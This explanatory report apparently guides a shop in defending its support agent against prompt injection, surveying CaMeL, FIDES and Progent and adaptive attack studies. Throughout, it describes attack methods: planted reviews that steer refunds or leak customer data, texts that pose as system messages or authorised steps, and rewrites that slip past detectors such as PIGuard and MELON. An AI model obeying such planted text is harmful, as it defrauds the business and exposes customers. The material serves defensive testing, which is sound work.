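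Google DeepMind found a flaw in this design. If the user asks the agent to email a document to Bob, using the address in the meeting notes, the quarantined model has to extract that address. Someone who can write to the notes can make it extract the attacker's address instead. The privileged model will then send the document there, following its original plan, without having read the planted text.

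DeepMind's system, CaMeL, addresses this by tracking the data as well. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of Python, before any part of the system reads outside text. A special interpreter runs the program line by line. It tags each value with "capabilities", which record where the value came from and who may read it, and anything derived from the value inherits these tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. For example, an email to Bob can go out if his address came from a trusted source. Otherwise the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

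Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), works on a similar principle but lets the model plan as it goes. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the program combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read it.

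Two rules then govern the tools. A consequential call, such as a refund, may go ahead only if the model chose it based on trusted data and all its arguments are trusted. A call that sends information out may go ahead only if every recipient is on that information's list of readers. Ordinary code applies both rules, so the wording of an attack doesn't affect them.

### One refund, step by step

A logged-in customer asks for a refund on her cracked kettle. The shop labels its instructions and order database as trusted and all reviews as untrusted. FIDES also treats her message as trusted by default.

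The model looks up the order and gets the date, the price of 60 euros and the delivery address. All of this data is trusted, and only the shop and this customer may read it. The model then fetches reviews of the kettle to see whether other buyers had the same trouble. One review contains the stranger's planted instructions to refund his coffee machine and email this customer's details to an outside address.

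Suppose first that the program puts the reviews straight into the model's input. The input now contains untrusted text, so everything the model decides from then on counts as untrusted. If the model obeys the review and proposes the 3,000-euro refund, the check rejects it. But the check also rejects the honest 60-euro refund, because the model proposed it after reading the same review. When Costa and colleagues tested an ordinary agent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without these checks and 37.5% with them.

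FIDES avoids much of this loss by storing the reviews in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. To find out whether other kettles arrived cracked, the planner passes the variable to a quarantined model and requests a yes-or-no answer. The planted text may change that answer, but it can't use it to carry an order number or an email address. The shop's policy can therefore let the planner read this untrusted answer and still issue a refund.

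The stranger's text could now reach a tool only if the planner used something extracted from a review as an argument to that tool. The checks treat the possible calls as follows.

| Proposed call | Where the key argument comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund €60 for the kettle | Order number and price from the database | Allowed |
| Refund €3,000 for the coffee machine | Order number from a review | Blocked, because the order number is untrusted |
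| Email a confirmation to the customer | Address from her account | Allowed |
| Email her order details to an outside address | Address from a review | Blocked, because the address is untrusted and its owner may not read the details |

CaMeL would reach the same results by writing a program before it reads any reviews or attachments, so neither can add steps to it. The program might fetch the order, ask the quarantined model whether the attachment shows damage, and, if it does, refund the price of that order and email the address on the account.

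Progent, built by Shi and colleagues, checks the name and arguments of each call against a list of rules rather than tracking where data comes from. For this conversation, the rules might allow a refund only for the kettle's order number and up to 60 euros, and an email only to the customer's address. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, so it would block the refund for the coffee machine. This approach is easier to add to an existing agent because Progent only has to sit between the agent and its tools.

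### What the designs cost, and how well they work

With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped every attack in Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, while an ordinary agent let through 152. But the researchers decided which data to label untrusted by looking at which fields the benchmark's attacks used, and a shop doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so it would trust a gift-message field that the shop's engineers added to orders and forgot to label.

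The agents also get less done. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks. An ordinary agent completed 37.5% under the same checks and 98.8% without them. FIDES failed many of the tasks by design, because they told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. It did better with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Each call to the quarantined model also takes time. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a paper from a security vendor, Tallam and Miller (2025) estimate that an agent with ten emails to process could need more than ten seconds, which is too long for a support chat. They suggest reusing stored plans for common requests, which would suit a shop where most customers want one of a few things.

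AgentDojo may also overstate how well the designs work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested existing defences on more open-ended tasks, where some of the text the agent reads contains helpful instructions, as the warehouse's note does. Nearly all the defences with near-perfect scores on older benchmarks struggled. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's and Progent's checks to agents that run shell commands, and neither reduced attack success by a distinguishable amount. With Progent's rules, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. These results apply only to the benchmark's own adaptations, but they are a warning. A shell command can do almost anything, so it is hard to write a tight rule for it. The shop's problem is easier because a refund has an order number and an amount that a rule can check.

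### When a model writes the policy

In Progent, a language model usually writes the rules. It reads the user's request and lists the calls that the task needs. After a tool returns a result, the model may propose new rules, because the task may need calls that weren't evident from the request. An attacker can therefore plant an instruction in a tool result to try to get the model to permit the call the attacker wants.

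Progent checks each policy change with a solver, a program that can prove whether a logical formula is ever true. The solver determines whether the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. If it did, the change adds no permissions and takes effect at once. If the new policy would allow any additional call, someone has to approve the change, so the agent's permissions cannot grow without approval.

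In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo test, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though they automatically approved every widening of the agent's permissions to simulate a careless user. Three attacks aimed at the policy model raised the rate only slightly.

Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test in June 2026 with a much weaker model, the open Qwen2.5-7B, which they used both to run the agent and to write the policy. They took eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, paired each task with every planted attack for that setting, and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack described the harmful action as a harmless, already authorised step to get the policy model to add it to the rules. The table shows the share of pairings in which the attacker reached the goal.

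| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The office tasks lower all three means but don't test the defence, because those attacks never succeeded against the undefended agent. Excluding these tasks, the means are about 39%, 6% and 4%. Progent reduced attack success substantially with or without them, and the adaptive attack did no better overall than the standard one. This compares well with the defences inside or around the model. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve of those with adaptive attacks and broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

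This is still weak evidence that Progent can withstand a determined attacker. The disguise meant to fool the policy model also made the instruction less forceful, so the agent may have been less likely to follow it. The researchers tried only one template, did not optimise it, and did not test attacks that use only permitted calls. They work for a company that builds agent security tools, and they describe the results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. With Progent, the agent also completed fewer of its tasks under attack (about 26%, compared with 45.2% without it) and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

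Other work suggests that the main weakness is the model-written policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's updates may relax the rules when a tool result is hostile. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tested agents whose policy a language model selects. Adaptive attacks breached them in about 10% of banking scenarios but in none from three other settings. If a sound policy is in place before the attack begins, the attacker can at most steer the agent among the actions the policy allows.

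A shop can write such a policy by hand more easily than the maker of a general assistant can. Its customers want to track a parcel, return a kettle or change an address, and its engineers can list the calls that each of these needs. On a second benchmark, Shi and colleagues found that 3.9% of attacks succeeded against model-written policies and none succeeded against human-written rules. Engineers also make mistakes, but they can review a short list of rules before launch, and customers can't change those rules through anything they tell the agent.

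### What these designs leave open

For the shop, the largest gap in these defences is that they don't protect against a dishonest customer. Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest and that attacks arrive only through tool results. CaMeL relies on the same assumption. This is reasonable for an office assistant, which works for its user, but the shop's agent works for the shop, and the user may be the attacker. If a customer asks for a refund she isn't entitled to, a policy derived from her request will permit it.

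FIDES would let the shop label a customer's message as untrusted, but a strict policy would then block every refund, because every refund starts with such a message. The shop can instead track the origin of data to protect itself and its customers from strangers who plant text, and set fixed limits in the refund tool to protect itself from its customers. Progent also supports such limits, as general rules that a task's own policy can't override.

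A harmful action that the policy allows will still go through. In the example above, the planted text or a forged photograph could still turn a no into a yes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a related attack, "branch steering", in which the attacker pushes the agent onto a dangerous path that its own plan already contains. A customer with an intact kettle and a good forgery can still commit ordinary fraud and get 60 euros, but the check limits the theft to the price of her own order.

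CaMeL also checks each call separately, using the tool, its arguments and the source of those arguments (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). A daily cap on refunds needs a running total across all conversations, so the shop has to keep that total in the refund tool or elsewhere outside the agent.

None of these checks ensures that an answer is true or polite. Air Canada's chatbot misled Jake Moffatt without needing to call a tool, and all three designs would have let the reply through. Attackers can exploit this gap too. A quarantined model that summarises reviews may repeat a planted line telling buyers to ring a false support number, and the customer who rings it then takes the harmful action instead of the agent. Shi and colleagues place attacks on text outputs outside Progent's scope, along with attacks that lead an agent to prefer one permitted product over another, such as a review that gets it to recommend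 a worse kettle.

With these designs, the strongest promise the shop could make is that no text in a review will cause a refund on another order or send a customer's details to an outside address. That promise holds if the labels and rules are right and every call goes through the check. It does not cover how often the agent is wrong or rude.

### Human approval

A deterministic check can refer cases it can't settle to a person. If the refund tool enforced the shop's 100-euro threshold, for example, the agent couldn't pay a larger sum without an employee's approval.

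In most of the research, the user approves the agent's actions. At the shop, that would be the customer, who will readily approve her own refund. Her approval is useful where her own interests are at stake, for instance before the agent emails her details to a new address. To protect the shop's money, an employee has to make the decision.

Approval works only if people read what they approve. Willison worries that people who face constant requests will start approving all of them, and he notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. Shi and colleagues report that human review cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks to zero, but they assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. They also found that the solver cleared all but 6% of policy changes without human approval. This may be the more useful finding, because employees who get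 fewer requests can give each one more attention.

If the agent writes the summary that the employee reviews, an attacker who has fooled the agent may also fool the employee. The approval screen should therefore take the order, date and amount from the database, and show the customer's claim separately, labelled as a claim. Even then, approval guarantees only that a person looked at the request, and its value depends on how carefully that person still checks after reviewing dozens of requests that day.

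### What a shop can use today

The shop can write prompts and delimiters itself, and the model it rents has already been trained to resist attacks. It can also download injection detectors such as Llama Prompt Guard 2. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added constitutional classifiers to its own service to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's customers get that protection but can't adapt it to enforce their own rules, such as a refund policy.

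Progent's code is public, and the researchers connected it to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two common toolkits for building agents. A version that runs as a proxy needs no changes to the agent, but it can't check built-in tools that bypass the proxy. Microsoft has published the code for FIDES, but the shop would have to adopt the FIDES planner and label its own data. CaMeL would take the most work, because the shop would have to rebuild the agent around the interpreter.

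The shop's own programmers can set fixed limits on refunds and emails without any of these systems, whichever model the shop rents. They can also stop the agent from fetching reviews in any conversation in which it can issue a refund. The agent would then know less about faults other customers have reported, but the stranger's review could no longer influence a refund.

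## Hand-written and adversarially generated test cases

The shop has to test whatever defences it chooses, and so far it has 200 test cases that its engineers wrote by hand. Each case includes a situation (such as an order delivered 45 days ago), a customer's message, sometimes a hostile review, and what the agent must or must not do. The engineers settled all of this before the test, so the test set is fixed. Fixed cases are good at catching known faults, but the shop needs an adaptive attacker to find unknown ones.

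### What a hand-written case can establish

A hand-written case can confirm that a known rule holds, most reliably when ordinary code enforces the rule. If the refund tool enforces a 30-day limit, engineers can test it on day 30 and day 31. They can also try an amount one cent above the price paid and a second refund on the same order. The code handles the same call the same way every time, so a few boundary cases are almost enough to confirm that the rules hold. If a rule exists only in the system message, passing the same cases shows only that the model followed it on that occasion, with that wording.

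Hand-written cases can also serve as regression tests, which check whether an old failure has returned. After an agent wrongly issues a refund, the engineers can save the conversation and rerun it whenever they change the instructions or the developer replaces the model.

The third use is to check that ordinary requests still work. An agent that refuses everybody passes every attack case, so a suite made up only of attacks rewards excessive caution. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how ten defences affected ordinary tasks. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older, small OpenAI model, completed 66.7% of these tasks with no defence and 43.9% with PIGuard, a detector that removes sentences that look like injections. The shop would notice a loss of that size only if its suite had plenty of honest requests. Some of them should resemble attacks, such as a customer pleading for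 an exception or quoting an email in which the shop told her to disregard an earlier invoice.

Researchers also use fixed test sets, and many of the defences described so far have scores on the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (2024). Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, explain that AgentDojo pairs ordinary tasks with malicious ones, giving more than 900 combinations. In the banking setting, 16 user tasks and 9 malicious tasks make 144 cases. The malicious instruction sits where a stranger's text would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks whether the money moved or the email went out.

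The shop should copy that last feature, because a test that searches the agent's reply for the word "refunded" can miss a real refund or count one that never happened. Checking the payment records shows whether the agent issued the refund. AgentDojo also gives the agent each malicious task as if the user had requested it. If the agent can't complete the task even then, its failure to do so under attack isn't evidence that the defence works.

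### Why passing the list says little about attackers

People who write test cases usually share the assumptions of the people who built the defence, and at the shop they are the same people. They wrote the 30-day rule with a particular cheat in mind, perhaps someone who forges a notice from management, so they test for forged notices and may leave out direct requests like those that worked on Instagram.

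Many developers also use known attacks to build a defence and hope that it will generalise, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out. The public collections of attacks are small, so a defence can end up fitted to their peculiarities instead. Doing well on familiar cases is still useful in most applications of machine learning, but an attacker can deliberately choose an unfamiliar one.

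In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a small change to an attack gets it past PIGuard. A user asks a banking agent to pay a bill in which an attacker has planted text. In AgentDojo's standard attack, the text is written as a personal message from the user telling the AI assistant to make a payment, and PIGuard deletes nearly all of it. Ma and colleagues used a program to rewrite the text as an ordinary bill, with a tiny fee and a notice that the payee's account had changed. No sentence in it read like an instruction to a machine. PIGuard let all of it through, and the agent paid the attacker. The shop's equivalent might be an attachment that looks like a return form from the warehouse.

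A fixed test set can also make a defence look effective when the model itself resisted the attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, fell for AgentDojo's standard attack in 0.3% of cases with no added defence, so any detector added to it would have seemed to work very well. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), leading models have resisted nearly all the attacks in the fixed injection benchmarks since autumn 2025. A shop that uses a recent model can therefore expect a near-perfect score on old attacks whether or not its own safeguards work.

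### How an adaptive attack works

In most adaptive attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores each one by trying it on the agent, selects the best, and updates the attack method. Nasr and colleagues use this loop to describe attackers ranging from programs that compute gradients to people typing prompts.

AutoDojo, the program that Ma and colleagues built on top of AgentDojo, is a simple version. It keeps a ranked list of the planted texts it has tried. A language model reads the top five, writes a diagnosis of why some worked better than others, and then writes one new text, usually by revising a leading entry or combining two. The program puts the new text into the document the agent will read and counts the successes. After six rounds it returns the best text it has written. If x is the planted text, g the attacker's goal, and C a set of user requests that all lead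 the agent to read x, the score is

S(x) = the number of requests c in C for which the agent carries out g.

Suppose an attacker can post a review of a kettle and wants the shop's agent to email order details to an outside address. The attacker doesn't know what the next customer will ask, so the test tries each review with 20 different questions about kettles. A review that poses as a system alert succeeds with none of them, and one written as a manufacturer's recall procedure succeeds with 3. The program generating the reviews keeps the recall idea but changes how the review refers to the customer's order, and the new version succeeds with 7. Using 20 questions instead of one distinguishes a review that succeeded once by luck from one that works about a third of the time.

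This attacker doesn't know which defence the agent has and learns only how often its text succeeded. A real thief would know at least his success rate, because the stolen data or money would reach him.

### Four kinds of attacker

Attackers that follow this loop differ in the access they need, in what they cost, and in how varied their attacks are.

| Attacker | Access needed | Cost | Variety of attacks |
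|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient method | The model's internals | High: about 1.5 hours on a powerful graphics processor per attack on a small model | Low: strings of odd characters around a fixed request |
| Reinforcement learning | Replies or scores from many attempts | High: the attacking model needs training | Often low, because training favours whatever has already worked |
| Search by a language model | Replies, or only whether each attack worked | Moderate: about 0.6 hours per attack in the same study | Moderate: readable texts, within the attacking model's range |
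| People | A chat window | High: skilled people's time | High |

Gradient methods calculate which changes to the text would make the model more likely to produce a chosen output. The best known, GCG, replaces individual tokens. Nasr and colleagues report that it takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise 20 tokens. Text is hard to optimise this way because changing one token can alter the model's behaviour unpredictably. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient with random choices in two AgentDojo settings, attacks succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% with the real gradient. The shop couldn't use the method on a rented model. It could prepare attacks on a small open model, but when Hofer and colleagues did this, their attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

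In reinforcement-learning attacks, the attacker is a language model, and training makes it more likely to write the kinds of text that have earned a reward. It needs no access to the target's internals, but it needs some early successes to learn from. It may also settle on one trick. Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker, for example, beat training-based defences mostly by impersonating system messages.

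A language model can search for attacks without being retrained if its input includes the results of earlier attempts, as in AutoDojo. Hofer and colleagues used a method called TAP, in which one model writes variations of an attack, a second scores the agent's responses, and the program develops the best variations further. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP's plausible pretexts succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for GCG, which needs access to the model's internals.

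Human testers need the least access and bring the widest range of ideas, but they are slow and expensive, and some are much better than others.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, used all four kinds of attacker in a paper presented at USENIX Security 2026. For each of twelve published defences, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and did not tightly limit computing power. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success near zero.

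| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
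| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The gap between fixed and adaptive tests is clearest for Spotlighting (a version of the delimiter defence) and Prompt Sandwiching. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate was 2% for the fixed attacks and 96% for the adaptive search.

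The successful attacks help explain the collapse. Prompt Sandwiching restates the user's request, on the assumption that an injection distracts the model from it. The search found texts that presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the request gives the agent no reason to skip that step.

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they must have come from the outside text. An attacker who knows this can write an instruction that cancels itself when the agent is only summarising a document. Even with no information about MELON, the search found texts that happened to work only in the real run and succeeded 76% of the time.

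These results show that a near-zero score on a fixed set can't be treated as an estimate of what a capable attacker could achieve. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, and they checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely fooled the scoring. The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because each was tested using its own original procedure and the procedures differ. They also can't be used to predict how often a customer would succeed, because the attackers had generous resources and, in the tests of detectors, the search program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a customer of the shop would never see.

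The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the result doesn't mean that a typical participant outperforms the search. The collective result is still relevant to a public support chat, because many people can try to break that too.

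### An attacker with less information

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models, and their results are closer to what the shop should expect from a competent stranger. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 AgentDojo cases. DataFilter and ProtectAI screen the text the agent reads. DRIFT has a language model plan the agent's actions and judge departures from it. ROPE blocks a tool call if a sensitive argument came from untrusted text.

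| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | AutoDojo succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. The defences that restrict what the agent can do, rather than judge what it reads, mostly withstood adaptive attacks. CaMeL blocked all of them but also kept the agent from finishing most of its ordinary work. DRIFT, the only defence in this group that relies on a model to judge instructions while the agent is working, became somewhat less effective.

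The 28.0% is PIGuard's worst result across the five models. On the other four, AutoDojo succeeded between 0.8% and 10.5% of the time, least often on Claude Haiku 4.5. These are all single estimates without error margins, so small differences mean little. Several of the same researchers also developed ROPE, so its good result needs confirmation by others. Narisetty and colleagues' wider complaint still applies to this class of defence, because most published scores come from attacks written before the defence existed. They also found no standard, independent adaptive test that covers all such systems.

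With no defence, AutoDojo did slightly worse than the fixed attack. Ma and colleagues required it to return a new text, although a real attacker would reuse the old one if it worked better. The shop should therefore use adaptive tests in addition to a fixed set, and count an attacker's goal as reached if either an old or a new attack succeeds.

Vague requests made the agent easier to divert. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the action and its details, and in 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. Only 24 cases were vague, so the second figure is rough, but the gap makes sense because a planted instruction doesn't have to look out of place when the user has delegated the decision to a document. The shop's engineers probably write clear test messages, whereas a real customer may attach a letter and write "please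 sort this out".

### What more attempts uncover

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark listed on the website of the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, measured how much an attacker gains from persistence. Three leading models attacked one another and themselves in 21 scenarios, such as getting an agent to reveal a password or approve a bad supplier. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered all of them, while the defender started afresh each round, much as the shop's agent does when the same person opens a new chat.

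The shop's 200 cases resemble the first round, in which attacks succeeded in 0.0% of contests against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over all 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively, and they were still rising when the tests stopped.

The gain came at least partly from the attacker's memory of earlier attempts. In a follow-up on three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while one with the same number of tries but no record of them succeeded in none of 36. In another follow-up, the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defender could also remember the earlier rounds. This supports letting the shop's system keep a record of suspicious requests across a customer's conversations.

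Average rates hid large differences between goals. In a larger repeat with 60 contests per model, Opus gave away the protected password in 38 and Gemini in 12. In a scenario that relied on forged authority, Gemini gave way in 47 and Opus in none. Jain and colleagues also added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the original task over later additions. This cut successful attacks in the forged-authority scenario from 13 of 45 to none, but left password leaks at 18 of 45. A shop that looked only at its overall pass rate might wrongly conclude that the paragraph had made its agent somewhat safer in every scenario.

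These tests are limited because the defenders produced structured answers and had no real tools, and because most combinations of attacker, defender and scenario had only five contests.

### Where automated attackers are weak

In Hofer and colleagues' tests against GPT-5, the automated attacker TAP succeeded in under 5% of individual trials. But one version of it succeeded at least once in four separate runs on 30% of the 80 task pairs.

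TAP's success depended heavily on how capable the attacking model was. When TAP had to find one text that worked across many tasks, its texts succeeded against GPT-5 4.7% of the time when GPT-5 wrote them and 0.4% of the time when the smaller GPT-5-mini did. The texts GPT-5 wrote never worked in the travel setting, which the researchers had left out of the search.

Some attacking models also refused the task because their developers had trained them not to write harmful text. In 37% of GPT-5-mini's unsuccessful searches, the final output was empty. The researchers described the job as a security assessment and penalised refusals, which cut empty outputs to 2%, but polite refusals rose from 10% to 21%. In some cases the attacking model wrote text warning the target not to trust it. Testers could easily log any of these outcomes as a successful defence.

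The model that scored the attacks was also unreliable. It never missed a real success, but only 52.3% of the successes it reported against Qwen3-4B and 29.4% of those against GPT-5 were real. AgentDojo's own checks corrected the final results, but the false successes still led the search to keep developing attacks that didn't work.

### From "our attacker failed" to "the system is robust"

Suppose the shop runs an automated attacker for a week and the attacker never gets a wrongful refund. The safeguards may be good, but the attacker may also have been too weak, refused to write attacks, run out of attempts, or pursued a goal that was impossible in the test environment.

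*RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, tested its defended models against a reinforcement-learning attacker called PISmith. In most configurations the attacker's reward stayed at zero throughout, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper says a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims only that its method resists fixed attacks.

That is the right conclusion for an attacker that never got started. A failure by a capable attacker is worth more, and one can estimate how much. Let q be the probability, before the test, that no working attack exists within the attacker's reach, and let d be the probability that this attacker would find one if it did exist. After the attacker fails, the probability that no working attack exists is

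q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − d)).

Suppose the shop starts with q, the probability that no working attack exists, at 50%. In the subset where Nasr and colleagues' participants succeeded in every scenario, a working attack always existed, and the search found one 69% of the time. If the shop's attacker is equally good and finds nothing, q rises to 76%. If the attacker would find an existing attack only 5% of the time, q rises only to 51%, and the shop has learned almost nothing from the week of testing.

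The useful thing to know about a test is therefore d, which the shop can estimate by running the same attacker against a weakened agent that it should be able to exploit. The shop can remove the added safeguards, or build a copy of the agent with a deliberate weakness, such as a refund tool that accepts a manager's approval typed by anyone. If the attacker can't exploit that copy, its failure against the real agent is very little evidence that the real agent is safe. The shop should also confirm that the agent can carry out the forbidden action when its instructions permit it. Ma and colleagues dropped AgentDojo's office setting because the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in more than half of its cases.

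As Nasr and colleagues point out, no test can prove a defence robust. The shop can still report which models attacked the agent, what they could see, how many attempts they had, how often they broke the weakened copy, and how often they reached each goal on the real agent.

### Generated cases that mislead

Attacks scored as successful need checking too. The agent may have promised a refund without issuing one, or refunded an order that really was within 30 days. Jain and colleagues found that their automatic checks could miss a secret that appeared inside a refusal, and could record a failure when the defender repaired code before approving it. An adaptive attacker makes such errors more common, because it exploits weaknesses in the scoring as readily as those in the agent. The shop should check payment records when an attack involves money, and a person should read the reply when success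 depends on its wording.

Generated attacks are often repetitive. A thousand texts that all pose as a message from head office test only one idea. Jain and colleagues counted only distinct successful inputs, and found that three attacking models together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many as the best of them alone, using three times as many contests. Variety matters even more if developers train a defence on the generated texts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that such training remains brittle when the examples cover too few strategies.

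An attack can also be unrealistic, for example if it depends on the exact wording of the customer's next question, a detector's internal score, or a review longer than the shop's form accepts. The shop can discard an attack if the form would reject its text. It should keep an attack that merely looks odd, like the strings GCG produces, because a stranger could still post it as a review. It should count attacks that need inside knowledge separately, because a former employee may have that knowledge.

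### A suite for the shop

The shop can keep its 200 hand-written cases but should change what they cover. About half could be ordinary requests, including vague ones, angry ones and a few that look like attacks. Most of the rest would test known rules at their boundaries. For refunds, they should cover the forged notice, the pleading customer, the lie about the delivery date and the honest mistake. The shop would add failures to the list as they occur.

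The generated test cases should start from the harms an attacker could cause and the routes they could use, rather than from a collection of famous attacks. The shop might choose three harms: a wrongful refund, a leak of another customer's order details, and a promise the shop doesn't offer. An attacker could pursue each through the chat, a review, an attachment or a gift message on an order, which makes 12 combinations. The tests should run on a copy of the shop with invented customers and no real payments. If three attacking models each get 15 rounds per combination and try each attack text in 20 situations, the agent handles at most 10,800 conversations, slightly more than a day's traffic. At the price per attempt in the email challenge that Willison discussed, that would cost about 900 dollars, plus the cost of the attacking models. A few skilled people should then spend some days on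 the combinations where the attacking models failed.

Someone outside the development team should keep part of the suite hidden. Jain and colleagues published 10 scenarios for development and kept 21 others for evaluation. The shop could hold back 4 of its 12 combinations, along with some ordinary requests. It should split the suite by goal and route, because splitting by wording would put variants of the same attack on both sides. The developers would learn how many hidden tests the agent failed for each goal, but not see the conversations. If they need to see one to repair a fault, that combination is no longer hidden, and the tester has to write a replacement.

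| Part of the suite | Written by | Visible to developers | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests and known rules | Engineers and support staff | Mostly | After every change |
| Past failures and confirmed attacks | Taken from incidents and tests | Yes | After every change, several times each |
| Generated attacks, 8 combinations | Attacking models, then people | Yes | Before a release and when the model changes |
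| Generated attacks, 4 combinations | The same, run by a separate tester | Totals only | Before a release and when the model changes |

A generated attack should become a regression test once a person has confirmed that it does real harm, it has worked more than once, and no existing case tests the same idea. The engineers then repair the fault, in code if they can, and save the attack with a few variants. They should also run the attacker again on the repaired agent, because the repair may have blocked only that wording.

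Replaying each attack once is not enough to confirm that a fault has been fixed. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same model, 67.2% of the trials succeeded again. At that rate, a single replay would miss an unfixed fault about a third of the time. Three replays would miss it about 3.5% of the time if every attack were equally repeatable, but more often in practice because some attacks work only occasionally.

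Saved attacks lose much of their value when the shop changes models. They succeeded in only 11.8% of trials when replayed against a different model, although those developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36. A new model may therefore resist nearly all the old attacks only because the attackers tailored them to its predecessor. The shop needs to generate new attacks against the new model to tell whether the agent has become safer.

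## How current models hold up, and what that says of a deployed agent

The shop can start with existing attack results for the model it rents, since developers publish them for each new model and outside testers publish their own. Some recent figures look excellent. In one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, succeeded 0.2% of the time. Before the shop's engineers cite such a figure as evidence for their own agent, they need to know what the attackers were allowed to do and how closely the tested system resembled theirs.

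### What 464 people found

Dziemian and colleagues published the results of their competition in March 2026. The security firm Gray Swan ran it over three weeks, with sponsorship from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, which acted as agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer.

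Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But attackers broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and Gemini in all 37. Agents that call tools, like the shop's, were the weakest group, with 4.8% of attempts succeeding.

The attackers could see the conversation beforehand, which helped them, but they were limited to a single text in a single place. The agent also took only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over a long exchange. Most of the models ran with their extended reasoning ("thinking") switched off. In a later replay of successful attacks, 30% worked against one model, Kimi K2, with thinking on and 35% with it off.

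For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. If the competitors had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, successes would have become less frequent. But competitors could also adapt a text that worked and enter it again elsewhere, which would help keep the success rate steady. For example, one person entered 63 nearly identical texts that posed as the control panel of a simulation, and between them these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

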